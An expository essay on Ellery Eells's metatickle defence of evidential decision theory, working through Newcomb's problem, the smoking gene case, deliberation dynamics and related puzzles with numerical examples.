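# Ellery Eells on Newcomb's problem and the tickle defense

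## Newcomb's problem and the two rules of choice it divides

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. Two seemingly sensible rules for making decisions give opposite advice about it. Most philosophers who have worked on the puzzle have given up one of the rules. Ellery Eells, a philosopher of probability and causation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought this unnecessary because he held that the rules agree once the person choosing knows enough about their own beliefs and desires.

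### The puzzle

Eells worked out his view in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), which he opens by asking the reader to imagine two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A being whose predictions you trust enormously has already settled what is in the opaque box. It put the million inside if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

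| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes rests on the principle of dominance. In Eells's version, you should do the first of two acts if it leaves you better off in either of two states of affairs and your choice has no causal effect on which state obtains. Both conditions hold here, because taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in each column of the table, and the prediction lies in the past, so your choice can't affect what is in the opaque box. Nozick already noticed that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would tell you to take both, whatever the friend saw.

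The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich among the philosophers who favor one box. The newer functional and updateless decision theories, which evaluate decision procedures and whole policies instead of single acts, also recommend it. Two-boxers reply that the people who left with a thousand could not have taken a million, because their opaque box was empty.

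### Two ways to calculate expected utility

Both camps agree that a rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Eells illustrates the idea with an example from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). You are bringing one bottle of wine to a dinner and can't remember whether your hosts plan to serve chicken or beef, but you think the probability of chicken is 0.6. White wine is worth 10 to you with chicken and −10 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 10 with beef. White has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, and red has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so you bring the red.

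Now suppose your hosts may change the menu to suit the bottle. Chicken has a probability of 0.9 if you bring white and 0.3 if you bring red. White rises to 8, red to 7, and you should bring the white. In general, where *p* is the probability of an outcome if you do the act A and *d* is its desirability:

SEU(A) = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ

Eells leaves open at this stage which probability *p* is. It might be the probability of the outcome conditional on the act, the unconditional probability of the state that leads to the outcome, or the probability that the outcome would follow if you were to do the act. The difference hardly matters in the wine example, because your hosts choose the menu in response to the bottle, so your choice of bottle is evidence about the menu and also influences it. In Newcomb's problem, your choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box but does not influence it.

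Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Eells calls the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, uses probabilities conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · D(Sᵢ & A)

Here the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, and D(Sᵢ & A) is the desirability of doing A in state Sᵢ. Eells's rough version of the rule is to perform the act that "makes the most desirable outcomes the most probable". The word "makes" is important because an act can make an outcome more probable either by helping to bring it about or merely by being a sign of it, and conditional probabilities reflect both in the same way.

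Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the influence. In David Lewis's formulation:

U(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) · D(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do. Your act can't affect which of these hypotheses is true, so their probabilities stay fixed as you compare acts.

With a reasonably good predictor, the numbers look like this. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets P(million | one box) at 0.9 and P(million | both boxes) at 0.1, and lets dollars stand for desirability. EDT then gives:

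V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For CDT, let *q* be the probability that the million is in the opaque box, whatever you do:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT favours both boxes by $1,000 for every value of *q*, which is the dominance argument over again.

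Subtracting one expected value from the other shows that EDT recommends one-boxing whenever P(million | one box) exceeds P(million | both boxes) by more than 0.001, so the predictor doesn't have to be especially good. If the two probabilities are equal, EDT favours both boxes by exactly $1,000, just as CDT does. Anyone who wants EDT to recommend two-boxing therefore has to show that a gap of 0.8 shrinks to less than 0.001, as Eells set out to do.

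The causal theorists thought it simpler to change the formula. Robert Stalnaker made one of the earliest proposals in a letter to Lewis of May 1972, *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He suggests replacing the conditional probability of S given A with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain". In Newcomb's problem that equals the probability of S, so the calculation favours taking both boxes. He writes that an act may well be evidence for a desirable state to which it contributes nothing, but "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it.

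### The smoking case

Newcomb's problem on its own was never a very good counterexample to EDT. Many people think one-boxing is right, and an evidentialist could agree with them. The story is also far-fetched enough that one might not trust any intuition about it. The critics wanted an ordinary case in which hardly anyone would accept EDT's answer.

They found it in smoking. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that it is correlated with cancer because a gene causes both cancer and an urge to smoke. Brad Armendt, in the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), calls this Fisher's smoking gene problem, after the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had defended a genetic explanation of the correlation. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but the example works as long as the smoker believes the genetic explanation.

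Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts numbers on the case. Smoking without cancer is worth 1 to you, and abstaining without cancer 0. Smoking with cancer is worth −9, and abstaining with cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. EDT then gives:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

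So under EDT, it seems you should abstain. That is odd, because you would enjoy smoking and are certain it won't harm you. Abstaining would spare you bad news about your genes without changing them. Smoking is better by 1 whether or not you are going to get cancer, so you should smoke according to both dominance and CDT.

The smoking case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing. Eells grants that such cases are "less fantastic" than the original and that almost everyone would agree about the right act in them. One can repeat the argument from riches here, since abstainers in this story get less cancer than smokers. That argument persuades many people in Newcomb's problem but almost nobody here, so the smoking case was a bigger problem for EDT.

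Stalnaker had sketched a version of it in his letter. His smoker is unsure whether smoking causes cancer or a genetic disposition causes both. Stalnaker adds that, on the genetic hypothesis, the man has no independent way of finding out whether he has the nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. Defenders of EDT would later contest this stipulation.

Three terms make it easier to say why. A *common cause* is a factor that brings about both an act and the state correlated with it, as the gene does here. A *symptomatic act* is one that is evidence of a good or bad state without causing it, as smoking is evidence of future cancer. And a fact T *screens off* an act A from a state S if, once you know T, learning that A has happened does not change the probability of S:

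P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

To illustrate this with figures invented to fit Schwarz's probabilities, suppose half of 1,600 people carry the gene. Nine in ten carriers get cancer, as does one in ten non-carriers.

| | Smokers | of whom get cancer | Abstainers | of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 700 | 630 | 100 | 90 |
| Non-carriers | 100 | 10 | 700 | 70 |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 | 800 | 160 |

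In the bottom row, 80 percent of smokers get cancer, compared with 20 percent of abstainers. This difference disappears within each of the rows above it. Whether or not they smoke, 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers get cancer, so the gene screens off smoking from cancer.

EDT recommends smoking after all to someone who knows which row they belong to. A carrier gets −8 from smoking and −9 from abstaining, and a non-carrier gets 0 and −1. People deciding whether to smoke don't usually know their genes. According to the "tickle defence" of EDT, they don't need to, because the urge they feel already reveals the gene. In Eells's version, the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires takes the place of the urge.

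It is natural to assume that the predictor in Newcomb's problem detected something about you that led to both the prediction and your choice, though the original story doesn't mention such a common cause.

### Eells's position

By the early 1980s the dispute about which act was right had become one about which theory was right. Brian Skyrms, who had devised one of the causal theories, describes the change in the *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for the reissue of Eells's book. Some people thought that an agent should ignore anything an act is merely a symptom of, and they built causal decision theories. Jeffrey's older theory came to be called "evidential" by contrast. Skyrms adds that Jeffrey thought CDT gave the right answer.

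Eells agreed with the critics of EDT that the correct act is to take both boxes. But he wrote that they "believe, as I do not," that the evidential principle should be given up. He claimed that EDT, properly applied, already prescribes the same acts as dominance and CDT, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general.

Eells reaches this result without weakening EDT. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Eells (1985) still describes EDT as the view that one should perform the act that would be the best possible evidence of getting the good outcomes and avoiding the bad ones. On his account, a well-informed agent applies this same rule with different probabilities.

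Eells took trouble to keep causation out of the formula partly because he treated decision theory as part of Bayesianism, the view that probabilities are a rational person's degrees of belief. On this view, the theory concerns how a person's acts, preferences, values and beliefs should fit together. Its foundations are theorems showing that, if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, a probability function and a desirability function can represent them. EDT needs only those two functions. This reason has lost some of its force, since Armendt in 1986 and James Joyce in 1999 published theorems of the same kind for CDT.

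Economy is the more durable reason to avoid causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes philosophers who avoid causation because they find it metaphysically suspect from those who want to use fewer concepts, and it presents Eells's theory as a way of reaching CDT's recommendations "more economically". *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* helps explain the attraction. Probabilistic independence can be defined in a line of arithmetic, whereas philosophers still disagree about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. Also, if one values an act as Jeffrey does, by averaging over the ways it might turn out, its evidential expected utility is its desirability, so causal theorists have to say that a rational person sometimes passes over the more desirable of two acts.

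CDT, unlike EDT, needs a causal notion to decide which states it can use. Suppose you describe Newcomb's problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", at 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging with these unconditional probabilities gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so a formula that looks just like CDT's recommends one-boxing. CDT rules out this description because whether the prediction is right depends causally on what you do, and it has to make that judgment before the calculation can begin. EDT gives the same two values whether you use these states or the contents of the opaque box.

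Eells's agents still have causal beliefs. They believe in the gene, or in whatever the predictor detected, and those beliefs shape their conditional probabilities as any other belief would. Eells denied only that the formula has to mention causes. Its simplicity has no value if EDT gets the cases wrong, and Eells claimed important advantages only for a *successful* evidential treatment.

He defended the position for about a decade, in these works:

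- **1980:** *Newcomb's Paradox and the Principle of Maximizing Conditional Expected Utility*, his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley. The book's *Preface* credits Charles Chihara as supervisor.
- **1981:** "Causality, Utility, and Decision", in *Synthese*.
- **1982:** *Rational Decision and Causality*.
- **1984:** two papers in *Theory and Decision*. "Newcomb's Many Solutions" examines the analyses of Isaac Levi, Terry Horgan and Henry Kyburg. "Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation" answers two objections with a theory of how deliberation unfolds over time.
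- **1985:** "Causal Decision Theory", a conference paper; "Reply to Jackson and Pargetter", on a criticism of the tickle defence; and "Weirich on Decision Instability".
- **1986:** "Common Causes and Decision Theory", with his Wisconsin colleague Elliott Sober. Eells and Sober (1986) drop an assumption of the 1982 book, that a common cause screens off its effects from one another, and rest the defence on premises about rational deliberation.
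- **1989:** *The Popcorn Problem*, a reply to an alleged counterexample by Jordan Howard Sobel.

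## Eells's argument that evidential reasoning recommends both boxes

The easiest way to make EDT recommend both boxes is to give the chooser a *tickle*, a noticeable sign that screens off the act from the state. Huttegger imagines that your left little finger tickles if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. Your choice is good evidence about what is in the box until you notice whether your finger tickles, at which point you know what is in the box and your choice is no further evidence about it. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whether or not your finger tickles, so EDT recommends it.

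In the smoking case, the tickle is the urge to smoke, but a gene might lead people to smoke without giving them an urge they could recognize. There is also no reason in Newcomb's story to think you can feel whatever the predictor detects. If EDT needed a tickle to get the right answer, its critics could describe a case without one.

### The metatickle

Eells replaced the tickle with the *metatickle*, the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. He thought a rational agent should always have one. In a passage from his 1982 book, quoted by Huttegger, Eells assumes that a common cause works on a rational person by giving them certain beliefs and desires, and that a rational evaluation in light of these "leads to the conclusion that the symptomatic act is the best act". So a gene that makes a rational person smoke does it by changing how much they want to smoke or what they believe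 about smoking. They don't have to feel an urge, as long as they know what they want and believe.

Each version had critics. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published "Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong" in 1983. Campbell and Sowden reprinted it in their 1985 collection, *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, with a postscript on what Eells had called the metatickle defense, followed by a short reply from Eells.

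Applied to Newcomb's problem, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A common cause lies behind both your choice and the prediction.
2. The common cause affects a rational person's choice only through their beliefs and desires.
3. You believe that this is how the common cause affects you.
4. You know your relevant beliefs and desires. Call the proposition that describes them R.
5. So R screens off your act from the prediction.
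6. So EDT agrees with dominance and recommends both boxes.

The idea behind the first conclusion is that an onlooker who sees you take one box learns something about what you believe and want, and therefore about whatever the predictor detected. You can't learn anything this way because you already know R.

To see exactly what this requires, let C be the common cause, M the million's being in the box, and A either of the two acts. Then:

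P(M | A, R) = P(M | C, A, R) · P(C | A, R) + P(M | not-C, A, R) · P(not-C | A, R)

A appears in all four terms on the right. If R screens off the act from the common cause, A drops out of P(C | A, R) and P(not-C | A, R). If the common cause screens off the act from the million, A drops out of the other two terms as well. The probability of the million is then the same for both acts, so EDT favors taking both boxes by $1,000, as CDT does. The last step depends on one act being better in both states, which is true in Newcomb's problem but not in Sobel's Popcorn Problem.

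Since the probabilities in EDT are degrees of belief, the calculation depends on what you believe about the common cause. If you thought the predictor relied on something that influenced your choice without going through your beliefs and desires, your choice would still be evidence about the prediction after you knew R, even if you were wrong about the predictor.

Huttegger thinks the argument could work without a common cause. Jeffrey's 1981 version relies only on the point that you act on the beliefs and desires you have when you finish deliberating. By then, your act provides no evidence beyond what those attitudes already provide. Huttegger compares them to what statisticians call a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about some question. For example, to estimate a coin's bias from 100 tosses, you need only the number of heads, not their order.

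In *Newcomb's paradox* (2016), a chapter of the reissued 1982 book, Eells applied his argument to the two boxes. He argued there only that someone who follows EDT can consistently take both, not that doing so is correct.

### A thousand choosers

Suppose 1,000 people face the two boxes, and the predictor checks which way each person is leaning. It finds that 500 lean toward taking only the opaque box, and for them it puts the million in that box. It finds that the other 500 lean toward taking both, and for them it leaves the opaque box empty. Nine in ten people then choose the way they were leaning.

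| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward one box, million inside | 450 people get $1,000,000 each | 50 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Leaning toward both boxes, opaque box empty | 50 people get $0 | 450 people get $1,000 each |
| Average payoff | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Of the 500 people who take one box, 450 find the million, compared with 50 of the 500 who take both. The probabilities of finding it are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, as in Huttegger's version of the problem. Someone who follows EDT and knows only these figures will take one box, as EDT seemed to recommend.

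If you know that you lean toward one box, the opaque box certainly contains the million, and taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If you know that you lean toward both, the opaque box is certainly empty, and taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is better by exactly $1,000 in either case. One-boxers do better on average only because more of them lean toward one box and so find the million there.

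In this example, the leaning plays the role of R. Eells's agents know their own beliefs and desires, so they know which row they are in, and EDT recommends the same choice in either row.

### How much self-knowledge the argument needs

In 1981 Lewis conceded that the tickle defense establishes that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", at least if being rational includes knowing oneself. But he objected, in a passage Huttegger quotes at length, that decision theory should also serve people who are only partly rational. Such people may be unable to tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act, or something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices.

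In this example, even slight uncertainty about your own leaning is enough for EDT to recommend one box. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that you lean toward one box. Taking one box would raise your confidence to 99.9 percent, while taking both would lower it to about 92 percent. Since the million is there only if you have that leaning, EDT values one box at about $999,000 and both boxes at about $918,000. You would have to be roughly 99.99 percent sure of your leaning before EDT recommended both boxes. The threshold is this high because the million is a thousand times the sum in the transparent box. With the figures for the smoking case, being 99 percent sure about your gene is enough for EDT to recommend smoking.

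Huttegger has two replies to Lewis. One is that every normative theory of decision idealizes. CDT needs probabilities for hypotheses about how everything you care about depends on what you do, and ordinary people may not be able to work those out either. The other is that to find out whether EDT and CDT agree, we should compare the best version of each, and that whether a given person can use the theory is a separate question.

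The second reply seems right on whether EDT itself prescribes one-boxing, since the answer should not depend on people who can't supply the probabilities EDT needs. The first reply is weaker in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends both boxes for every value of *q*, so you can follow its advice without knowing anything about your leanings. CDT therefore still has an advantage in the case under dispute for people who know themselves imperfectly, which is presumably everyone. Eells saw some force in this objection. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes him as saying it was desirable for a decision theory to be "applicable to less sophisticated agents".

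Huttegger also thinks self-knowledge is less demanding than it sounds, and borrows a point from Stalnaker's work on game theory. It's hard to see how people could act on beliefs they had no access to at all. If some of their beliefs are unconscious, their beliefs about those beliefs can be unconscious too. This answers the worry that agents would have to be able to put R into words, but it doesn't give them the precision the example requires.

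Lewis's other kind of partly rational person, whose choices have some source besides their beliefs and desires, is a problem for the second premise. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) describes an agent who believes that space aliens influence their choices in a random 1 percent of the problems they face, and that they can't detect this before choosing. The agent has every other decision-making virtue and is fully rational in the other 99 percent. They can't know in any particular case that their choice depends on their beliefs and desires alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that decision theory doesn't apply to them.

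The alien example shows that rationality does not require the premise. It also leads EDT to the wrong answer, but only if the predictor can foresee what the aliens will do. In that case, your act is evidence about the prediction even after you know R. Otherwise, the aliens' interference is noise and gives you no evidence about what is in the box.

Huttegger accepts this limit. He says it is not obviously irrational to believe that a predictor knows more than you do about how you decide. An agent who believes this does not expect to act with what Huttegger calls integrity, which means choosing purely on the basis of one's probabilities, desires and accepted decision rule. He considers this a peculiar position, and thinks EDT and CDT can agree as long as the agent is not in it. But Newcomb's problem may put many people in this position, because a being that has earned your enormous trust as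 a predictor of your choices plausibly knows more about them than you do.

Frank Ramsey had made the broader claim that our present choices are never evidence, for us, about past events, and that "to us now what we do affects only the probability of the future". If he was right, nobody faces Newcomb's problem, whatever they know about themselves. Huttegger's claim is more modest because it allows that your choice may be evidence about the past when you don't expect to act with integrity.

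### Slips between choice and act

Even perfect self-knowledge creates a difficulty. Suppose R makes it certain that you will take both boxes. The probability of the million given R and taking only one box is usually defined as the probability that all three hold, divided by the probability that R holds and you take only one box. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined, and EDT cannot compare taking one box with taking both.

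In his 1984 paper on deliberation, Eells put the probability of an act at the moment of choice "very close to 1 or very close to 0", so he did not need complete certainty. Huttegger treats complete certainty as the limit of cases near it. Either way, there has to be some small probability that you will choose the other act, and the argument depends on what you think doing so would indicate.

If R settles what you choose, you can do otherwise only by a slip, such as deciding on both boxes and then walking off without the transparent one. We can treat the 50 people in each row who acted against their leaning as people who slipped. The predictor foresaw none of their slips, so slipping gave them no evidence about what was in the box. If it had foreseen one of the 50 slips in the top row and left that person's box empty, the two-boxers in that row would average $981,000, compared with $1,000,000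 for the one-boxers. EDT would then recommend one box to someone who was certain that they leaned toward one box.

Jeffrey discusses a case of this kind, suggested by Bas van Fraassen, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two isolated prisoners must each decide whether to confess. With the figures that Sobel reports, your sentence in years is:

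| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | 4 | 0 |
| You stay silent | 10 | 1 |

Confessing is better for you whatever the other prisoner does. But if the two of you are psychological twins, who think alike and know it, your silence is strong evidence of the other's silence. EDT then seems to recommend silence, because you will probably get one year if you stay silent and four if you confess. Eells's defense works here as it does with the boxes. Once you know the beliefs and desires that lead to your choice, the choice gives you no further evidence about your twin, and EDT recommends confessing.

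In van Fraassen's variant, each prisoner might fail to carry out a choice, and whatever would make one slip would probably make the other slip in the same way. Suppose you have decided to confess and expect that your twin has too. If you do confess, your twin almost certainly confesses, and you get four years. If you slip and stay silent, your twin has almost certainly slipped as well, and you get one year. So EDT ranks silence above confession even though you know your beliefs, your desires and your decision. Making slips very rare doesn't help, since a slip would be just as good evidence that the other prisoner had slipped.

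Sobel doubts that the variant is plausible. A stroke might stop you from confessing, or a secret dose of a truth drug might make you confess against your decision, but it is hard to see why these things would happen to you if and only if they happen to the other prisoner. He adds that this doesn't matter, because the case is possible. Jeffrey took it seriously enough to give up his own rule that one should choose only acts that would still look best assuming one had decided on them.

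Eells and Sober tried to deal with slips in 1986, in the same paper where they dropped the assumption that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. Philosophers call a common cause that does screen off its effects a conjunctive fork, and not every common cause is one. When an atom splits and its halves fly off in opposite directions, the direction of one half is highly informative about the direction of the other, even if you already know that the atom split. If your choice and the prediction had a common cause of that sort, the derivation with C would fail.

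One can avoid the assumption by starting from deliberation. If R settles your choice, someone who knows R learns nothing further from the choice, whatever kind of cause lies behind it. The only remaining cases are slips, and Eells and Sober suggest that the agent should regard the direction of a slip as "random with respect to the outcome".

Armendt calls a requirement of this kind symmetric fallibility. For the prisoners, his version is:

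P(you choose silence but confess | R, S) = P(you choose confession but stay silent | R, S)

Here S is whatever the other prisoner does, and the equation has to hold for both confession and silence. It fails in van Fraassen's variant because, if the other prisoner confesses, you are more likely to have confessed by a slip than to have stayed silent by one.

Eells and Sober argue that a rational agent should believe that their slips are symmetric because the agent must think the problem is suited to standards of rational decision. If you believed that your act would match the other prisoner's however you deliberated, deliberating would have little point. They concede that CDT may give the right answer in such cases, but say this "poses little threat to EDT", because CDT does better only to the extent that the agent should not be applying such standards.

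Armendt agrees that deliberation is pointless if you can only end up doing one thing, but slips can be asymmetric in cases far from that extreme. He doubts that using decision theory can be more or less appropriate, and points out that even if it can, EDT still fails in problems where using decision theory is largely appropriate.

This objection seems to succeed. A prisoner who carries out 99 decisions in 100 has good reason to think carefully about whether to confess, and a correlation between the rare slips is enough for EDT to recommend silence. Eells and Sober's principle excludes the case, but they give no independent reason to think that such a prisoner is irrational or has no real decision to make.

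An evidentialist might do better to apply EDT to choices instead of acts. Given R, your *choice* to confess is no evidence about your twin, so if slips are rare, choosing to confess has the higher expected value. This would handle van Fraassen's prisoners without assuming that slips are symmetric, but it would change the theory Eells set out to defend, which ranks the acts themselves.

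## Whether thinking the choice over leads to two boxes

Someone who follows EDT and is facing Newcomb's problem for the first time will probably favor taking one box, since they think the million is much more likely if they take one (0.9) than if they take both (0.1). Eells's argument applies to them only once they know which beliefs and desires they will act on, and it isn't obvious how they learn this. Huttegger finds Eells and Jeffrey "somewhat cavalier" on this point, because they leave it unclear whether the relevant attitudes are the ones a person starts with or ones they form while thinking.

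Eells's later answer was that you form these beliefs while deliberating. As Sobel describes it, you calculate the expected values of the acts, incline toward one, recalculate in light of that inclination, and repeat until nothing changes. You can learn from this without observing anything new, because your inclination is evidence about what the predictor foresaw. A model of how your probabilities for your own acts change during this process is called a *deliberation dynamics*.

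### Skyrms's model

In 1982 Skyrms argued that an evidentialist who deliberates like this often fails to reach two boxes. Let *x* be the probability you currently give to your taking both boxes. In Huttegger's presentation, Skyrms makes two assumptions:

- While EDT gives two-boxing the higher value, *x* rises. While EDT gives one-boxing the higher value, *x* falls. When the acts tie, *x* stays where it is.
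- The gap between P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) depends on *x*. It is wide while you are undecided and shrinks smoothly to zero as *x* approaches 0 or 1.

The rule for *x* makes sense if you expect to follow EDT and treat an act's current value as your best estimate of its final value. The shrinking gap is Skyrms's version of the metatickle. As you become sure what you will do, you learn about the attitudes behind it, so you learn less from the act itself. If the gap stayed at 0.8 instead, you would become more and more certain of taking one box.

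EDT favors one box as long as the gap is larger than 0.001. To see where deliberation ends, suppose the gap is 3.2 · *x* · (1 − *x*), a formula invented for illustration. The gap peaks at 0.8 when *x* is one half and equals 0.001 when *x* is about 0.0003 or 0.9997.

| Probability of taking both boxes | Act that EDT favors | What happens to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.0003 | Both boxes | Rises to 0.0003 |
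| Between 0.0003 and 0.9997 | One box | Falls to 0.0003 |
| Between 0.9997 and 1 | Both boxes | Rises to 1 |

There are two stable end points. If you start out almost certain that you will take both boxes, you become certain of it. From nearly any other starting point, you grow more confident that you will take one box, but stop just short of certainty. There the gap is so small that the extra $1,000 balances it, and any further movement toward one box makes taking both look better. Skyrms describes this agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

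The invented formula affects the exact figures but not the two end points. The acts tie in the state of indecision, so EDT arguably permits either, while CDT still forbids taking one box. Even if we grant Eells that the correlation disappears when people are certain what they will do, his evidentialist may never become certain.

### Eells's appeal to urgency

Eells replied in his 1984 paper on deliberation. He kept the assumption that the gap closes as you near certainty, but dropped Skyrms's rule for how *x* moves. His agents also feel some urgency to decide, so they avoid indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that they end up taking both boxes.

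Huttegger objects that this is a new decision theory. The metatickle defense was supposed to leave EDT nearly as it was, and EDT evaluates acts using only probabilities and desirabilities, not whether the agent tends to rush or procrastinate. An evidentialist might count a dislike of dithering as a desire and include it in the payoffs, but this wouldn't favor taking both boxes over one, because dithering is presumably just as bad whichever act ends it.

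Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two boxes instead of one. In the example above, the undecided agent is 99.97 percent sure of taking one box, so doing that would seem to be the quickest way to end the indecision. To become certain of two-boxing, they would have to get past the middle range, where EDT favors one box. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, classes Eells's model as discontinuous, so perhaps his agents can jump over that range, but they would still need a reason to jump toward two-boxing.

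### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for *x* and changes the assumption about the gap. Eells's idea was that the correlation fades as you learn about your attitudes. You could know them completely and still be undecided, so there is no reason to tie the gap to how sure you are of your act. In Huttegger's model the two conditional probabilities therefore move separately from *x*. With M for the million's being in the box:

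- If P(M | one box) is greater than P(M | both boxes), P(M | one box) falls and P(M | both boxes) rises.
- If P(M | one box) is less than P(M | both boxes), P(M | one box) rises and P(M | both boxes) falls.
- Once they are equal, they stay equal.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of reflection halves the gap.

| Rounds of reflection | Gap | EDT favors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | One box, by $799,000 |
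| 5 | 0.025 | One box, by $24,000 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | One box, by about $560 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | Both boxes, by about $220 |
| 20 | 0.0000008 | Both boxes, by about $999 |

This agent grows more confident of taking one box for nine rounds, then more confident of taking both from the tenth round on. Skyrms's agent would have stopped when the two acts tied, because *x* stops changing at a tie, and the gap in Skyrms's model depends on *x*, so it stops closing too. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational person to stop there, because while some correlation remains, further thought may still reveal something relevant. He adds that even if reflection did pause at the tie, the slightest further narrowing of the gap would make taking two boxes the better act and restart deliberation.

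In the simplest version of the model, the two probabilities always add up to 1, so they meet at one half. The agent is then certain of taking both boxes but, oddly, thinks the opaque box is as likely as not to contain the million, despite trusting the predictor. Huttegger avoids this result by letting the probabilities vary independently. With a further assumption, they meet at zero, and the agent expects the opaque box to be empty. This changes how much the agent expects to win, but the agent takes both boxes in either version.

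The result depends mostly on the assumption that the gap closes, since any process that closes it will eventually turn an evidentialist into a two-boxer. Huttegger answers Skyrms, because his agents can't get stuck on the way. But he hasn't shown that reflection must close the gap, and with the usual payoffs it has to close more than 99.8 percent of it before an evidentialist takes both boxes. Time also matters, because in the example an evidentialist who has to choose after nine rounds takes one box, whereas CDT recommends both from the start.

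Huttegger accepts that deliberation may not remove enough of the correlation between your choice and the prediction. It might go in circles without yielding new information, or you might suspect that the predictor knows of hidden factors that steer your choice. If enough of the correlation remains, an evidential theorist takes one box. A causal theorist with the same suspicion still takes both, but Huttegger says that such theorists "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons", since they too doubt that their beliefs and desires determine what they do.

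Huttegger's result requires you to have at least a little doubt about the predictor. If you are certain that it never errs, you give zero probability to taking both boxes and finding the million. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that a coherent deliberator can't raise a probability of zero just by thinking. If you raised it, someone could buy a bet on the event from you for nothing and later sell it back to you at a positive price, profiting whatever happened. So as long as you give both acts some probability, the gap stays at 1, and EDT values one box at $1,000,000 and both at $1,000.

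Skyrms used this point to prove a general result. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts your act and arranges for you to be rewarded if the prediction is right. If the demon is right, the first act is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. If the demon is wrong, you get nothing. You are sure that the demon is right, and 90 percent sure that you will choose the first act. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. But if you become certain of the first act, you also become certain that the demon has arranged to reward it, so CDT values the acts at 1 and 0. Skyrms concludes that no coherent model in which these conditional probabilities change continuously can bring EDT and CDT into agreement from every starting point. He allows that Eells's side might rule out starting points like this one, though they would need a reason.

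### When neither act dominates

Closing the gap is enough in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes dominates. Khan asks what happens to Huttegger's agents in Death in Damascus, where neither act dominates. Death, who is good at predicting where you will be, tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay a small cost to flee to Aleppo, and you die if you are in the city where he has an appointment.

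| | Death's appointment is in Damascus | Death's appointment is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 0 | 10 |
| You flee | 9 | −1 |

As soon as you decide on either city, you have reason to think Death will be there and to prefer the other. On naive EDT, you should stay, since you will probably die either way and staying saves the fare. CDT's recommendation keeps changing as you deliberate. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, recommend using a chance device that makes you flee with a probability slightly below one half.

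Khan finds that EDT ranks staying and fleeing equally when P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and P(Death in Aleppo | flee) add up to 0.9. EDT recommends staying if the total is higher and fleeing if it is lower. If reflection moves the two probabilities toward each other at the same speed, which Khan thinks plausible, their total never changes, so the starting total determines which act you end up certain of. If you think Death is right 99 times in 100 wherever you go, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and you end up certain of staying. Someone who thinks Death a little more likely to pick Damascus might start below 0.9 and end up certain of fleeing. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, whether the acts tie depends on the difference between the probabilities, which reflection changes.

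Huttegger's evidentialist would match Joyce's causal theorist only if the probabilities moved unevenly and at exactly the right speeds. Khan calls such a reconciliation forced. The disagreement is fairly mild, though, because when Joyce's agent finishes deliberating, staying and fleeing have equal causal expected utility, so CDT permits both.

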